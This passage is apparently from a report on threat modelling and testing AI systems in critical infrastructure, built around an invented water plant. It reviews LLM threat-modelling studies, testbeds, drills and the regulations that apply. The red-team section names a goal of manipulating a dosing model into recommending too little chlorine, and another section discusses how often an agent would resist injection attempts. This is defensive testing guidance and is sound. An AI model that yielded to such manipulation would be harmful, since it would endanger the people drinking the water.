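Much of the recent research tests language models on an easier task, assigning a given threat to a STRIDE category. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) gave five models threats to 5G mobile networks, and the highest accuracy was 72%. The students' figure of 81% correct threats isn't a fair baseline for the models because the students had to find the threats themselves.

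Developers have released much stronger models since then, but size alone may not solve the problem. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) compared general models with models adapted to a specialist field, again on 5G threats. Larger models usually did better, but the gains were neither consistent nor large enough for reliable threat modelling.

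*ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system that writes attack trees, which are branching diagrams of the steps an attacker could take. A panel of language models scored the results, and a separate judge, built on a different family of models, gave scores within one level of the panel's in 97.6% of cases. This is a loose test of agreement, because two judges scoring at random on a five-level scale, for example, would be that close 52% of the time. The paper acknowledges that both families may share blind spots, and it relies on human experts for the final check. It also warns that the models could invent threats or attack steps that don't apply to the system being modelled.

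It is more useful to compare people who have a language model's help with people who don't. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat* (2024) describes such an experiment, in which people judge whether proposed threats are real. It reports a pilot with 41 students and a plan to collect the final data from industry practitioners.

For now, a utility could use a language model to review its threat model after its own team has finished. This order limits automation bias, and an engineer can check each suggestion against the plant. The team should count how many suggestions the engineer confirms and how many lead to a new control, because a list of 200 generic threats may take more time than it saves. The utility should also run the language model where it can keep control of the network diagram.

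### How far these results apply to plants

None of these studies involved a plant. The students had about 50 pages of documentation on a system they had never used, whereas operators may have run their pumps for 20 years. But the students had more security training than many plant engineers. Scandariato and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other fields or for systems of a different size.

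The percentages also count every threat equally. A utility that misses 64% of its threats could still find the three that might empty the town's tank, especially if it began with the physical harm, and one that finds 90% could miss the most serious threat. Checking against a catalogue also leaves out threats that arise from combinations, such as when the contractor booked maintenance on a standby pump for the wrong night, so a plant's true share of missed threats could be higher.

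The differences between teams seem more likely to carry over. Teams with the same training, method and catalogue produced between eight and 53 correct threats, and there is no obvious reason engineers at a waterworks would vary less.

### Are the assumptions true?

Every threat model makes assumptions, such as that a gateway passes data in only one direction. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) notes that analysts usually leave these assumptions unwritten, so nobody can test them later. The team should write down each assumption with a test and a date for repeating the test.

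The invented water plant depends on an assumption about its river. Its fallback is a fixed chlorine dose of 2.5 mg/L, and the chemist checked this against a storm in which the water used up 1.7 mg/L. The chlorine left in the water has to stay above 0.2 mg/L, so the fallback works only while the water uses up less than

2.5 − 0.2 = 2.3 mg/L

The chemist can look up the worst storms in the laboratory's records. If one of them used up 2.6 mg/L, the fallback would have failed that day even without an attack. A fixed dose of 3.0 mg/L would leave 0.4 mg/L after such a storm and 2.0 mg/L on a normal day, well below the legal maximum of 4.0 mg/L.

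Other assumptions need a physical test. A technician can check that the second chlorine sensor is independent by disconnecting the supervisory software and seeing whether the alarm still sounds. A tester can check the gateway by trying to send data through it from the office side.

Assumptions can also stop being true. Operators have long treated obscure equipment as low-risk because attackers were unlikely to find it. Help Net Security reports that 44% of respondents to a 2026 SANS Institute survey named devices reachable from the internet as an attacker's way in, up from 33% a year earlier. If a pump controller was left out of a threat model in 2023 because nobody knew it was there, that decision needs to be reviewed.

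The assumption that an AI cannot affect the plant also needs checking. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a survey in which only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety or continuity of service. Nozomi sells OT security products and co-sponsored the survey, so it benefits from a low number. But an operator without such a map cannot know which AI systems belong in its threat model.

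### Testing controls without endangering the town

Testing a dosing limit on a working water plant could poison the water, so engineers test it on stand-ins for the plant, which differ in how much of the equipment is real.

| Setting | What is real | What it tests well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Past sensor readings | Detectors, against many attacks | How the plant would react |
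| Simulation | The AI software at most | Dangerous attacks, many times over | Anything the equations leave out |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The controller | Limits, timing and control programs | Worn valves, air in pipes, sticking pumps |
| Physical testbed | A small working plant | Physical effects of an attack | Differences from the operator's own plant |
| The operator's plant | Everything | Alarms, switches and staff | Attacks too dangerous to try |

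In hardware-in-the-loop simulation, engineers connect a real controller to a computer that simulates the process. The computer calculates the flow and chlorine level and sends them to the controller as sensor signals. The controller sends back its pump command, and the computer calculates what the water would do next. For power systems, engineers can connect a simulated grid to a real protective relay, the device that signals a breaker to open, and safely simulate short circuits.

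Such a rig can expose a control that passes its own test but doesn't prevent the harm. At the water plant, for example, a tester who doubled the flow signal would see the simulated water get too high a dose, even though the controller still rejected forbidden doses.

Physical testbeds such as SWaT in Singapore include effects that a simulation may omit. If an attack works on a testbed, that is good evidence that it is physically possible, but the numbers measured there depend on the testbed's tank sizes and pump speeds. A utility shouldn't delete a path from its threat model just because the attack failed on a testbed, since it may still work at a plant with a smaller tank.

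The number of tests needed depends on the control. A hard limit is ordinary software, so until someone changes the program, a few tests at and beyond each bound are strong evidence that it works. A language-model agent may respond differently to the same input, so it needs many more tests. If it resists 300 independent injection attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, because an agent with that rate would resist all 300 about one time in twenty.

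### Red teams

A red team is a group that the operator authorises to attack its systems. When testing an AI workflow, the team should aim for a physical result, such as "make the model recommend too little chlorine and get the dose entered". Starting with a stolen office login can save the team weeks of work on a step already assumed in the threat model. On a live plant, the team normally stops before sending anything to a controller and continues on a test rig. The operator also needs written rules on which equipment is off limits and who can halt the exercise.

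If the red team's notes show that it reached its goal by a path missing from the threat model, the model was incomplete. If the red team used a listed path and the control failed to stop it, the control needs work. Finding nothing in two weeks is weaker evidence about the model, since a state group may have two years.

Few operators seem to do this regularly. In another 2026 SANS survey, only 14% of security leaders reported routine technical validation such as red teaming, and 43% said theirs was ad hoc or lacked major elements (Help Net Security, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren’t so*, 2026). SANS cautions that the sample of leaders was smaller than the main survey's. In the Nozomi survey, just over a third of respondents had controls to protect AI from manipulation, but only 7.6% were very confident in them because they had tested them.

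### Drills, with and without the AI

In a tabletop drill, staff talk through an incident together. It is cheap and can show that nobody knows who may turn off the AI or how to reach the supplier at night. The SANS Institute recommends one every quarter, with engineers shaping the scenario. However, the people who would have to run the plant may not be in the room. Leaders in the 2026 survey said their exercises required office IT security staff in 83% of cases, but plant managers, engineers and operators in only 58%.

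The same survey shows how much leaders and staff can disagree. Every security leader who answered expected their plants to keep running if all office systems were compromised. Of the 696 practitioners surveyed, 15% said their critical processes could keep producing safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours, 34% said they were partly capable, and 40% didn't know. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) also gives the 15% and 40% figures.

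The 15% figure comes from a question about running without the central control system, which is much harder than running without an AI. A plant that couldn't do this could still cope well without the AI by using conventional automation. Other SANS surveys reported more encouraging results. One found that 61% of water facilities had tested and confirmed that they could run manually, though SANS Institute doesn't say for how long. In 2023, 56% of organisations had a rehearsed plan for reduced or manual operation. An hour of manual running could satisfy either description, so these results don't contradict the lower figure. All these figures also rely on respondents' own judgements. The 40% who didn't know may be the most useful figure, because a drill would give those respondents an answer.

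At the water plant, a supervisor could begin by turning off the dosing model at the start of a day shift, with a chemist standing by and an agreed chlorine level at which the drill stops. Staff would switch to the fixed dose and take samples by hand for eight hours. The supervisor would record how long the switch took, what information staff lacked, and whether anything else stopped working when the model was turned off.

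A harder drill leaves the AI running on a training system and gives it false readings. Staff aren't told when this will happen, and they have to decide for themselves to stop using the AI. The plant's sampling plan assumes they will respond within one hour. If the night shift takes three, that assumption is wrong even though all the equipment works.

The most experienced operator should sit out at least one of these drills. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe risk.

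It is less clear how much drills improve recovery. Among organisations that tested their plans at least yearly and fully included OT, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Help Net Security points out that these are expectations. Organisations that test may also have more money and staff.

### Is the threat model current?

A reviewer can test whether a threat model is up to date by taking the last ten changes from the plant's maintenance and software records, such as a new sensor, a supplier's update or a new login, and looking for each one in the threat model. This is a better check than the date on the cover, because someone may have changed the date and little else. The team may have decided that a change didn't matter, but it should have recorded that decision. If three of the ten never reached the team, the triggers for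 reopening the threat model aren't working, and there are probably other unexamined changes.

The check should include people as well as equipment. If the threat model relies on a chemist to compare the old and new dosing models, and that chemist has since left, the control may no longer be in place.

### What official bodies ask for

The EU's AI Act (2024) is the most binding of the main texts on AI in infrastructure. It classes AI as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, among other services. The duties for these systems now start in December 2027. Makers have to manage risks throughout the system's life and design it to resist attacks, including data poisoning and inputs made to mislead the model. Operators have to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee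 it.

It may be hard to tell whether the Act covers a particular system. Its 2024 text defines a safety component partly as one whose failure endangers people or property, which seems to fit the chlorine model. But the introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect people or equipment and aren't needed for the service to function. A pump adviser sold to reduce electricity bills might fall outside the category, although an attacker could use it to empty the tank.

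The US texts from NIST are voluntary for private utilities, and the newest are unfinished:

- Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, a concept note of 7 April, announce guidance that will cover testing, resistance to attack, old equipment and fail-safe operation. The note describes the planned contents and asks for contributions, so it contains nothing yet that an operator could comply with.
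- Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, cover the security of AI systems, the use of AI for defence, and protection against attackers who use AI. This preliminary draft applies to organisations in general. Comments closed in January 2026.
- The draft revision of NIST's OT security guide expands the advice on asset management, which could help protect an AI workflow, but the announced updates don't mention AI.

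CISA's guidance on AI in OT is voluntary too.

### Why compliance is not enough

Laws and standards have to suit thousands of plants, so they can't specify every detail that an attack path at one plant depends on. An auditor can confirm that the water plant has a risk assessment, keeps logs and has named someone to oversee the AI, but these checks don't show that the second sensor is independent or that the fixed dose is high enough for the river's worst storm. Under the AI Act's 2024 text, makers of these infrastructure systems also assess their own compliance without an outside body, so they can repeat a mistaken design assumption in their compliance documents.

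Rules may also measure something other than the harm, as the US yearly average for chlorine does.

Compliance work still has value because logs kept for a regulator also help investigators, and a legal deadline can free money for tests that managers would otherwise postpone. But an auditor could learn more about the threat model by asking which test last failed and what the plant changed afterwards. If the plant has never recorded a failed test, it probably hasn't tested very hard.
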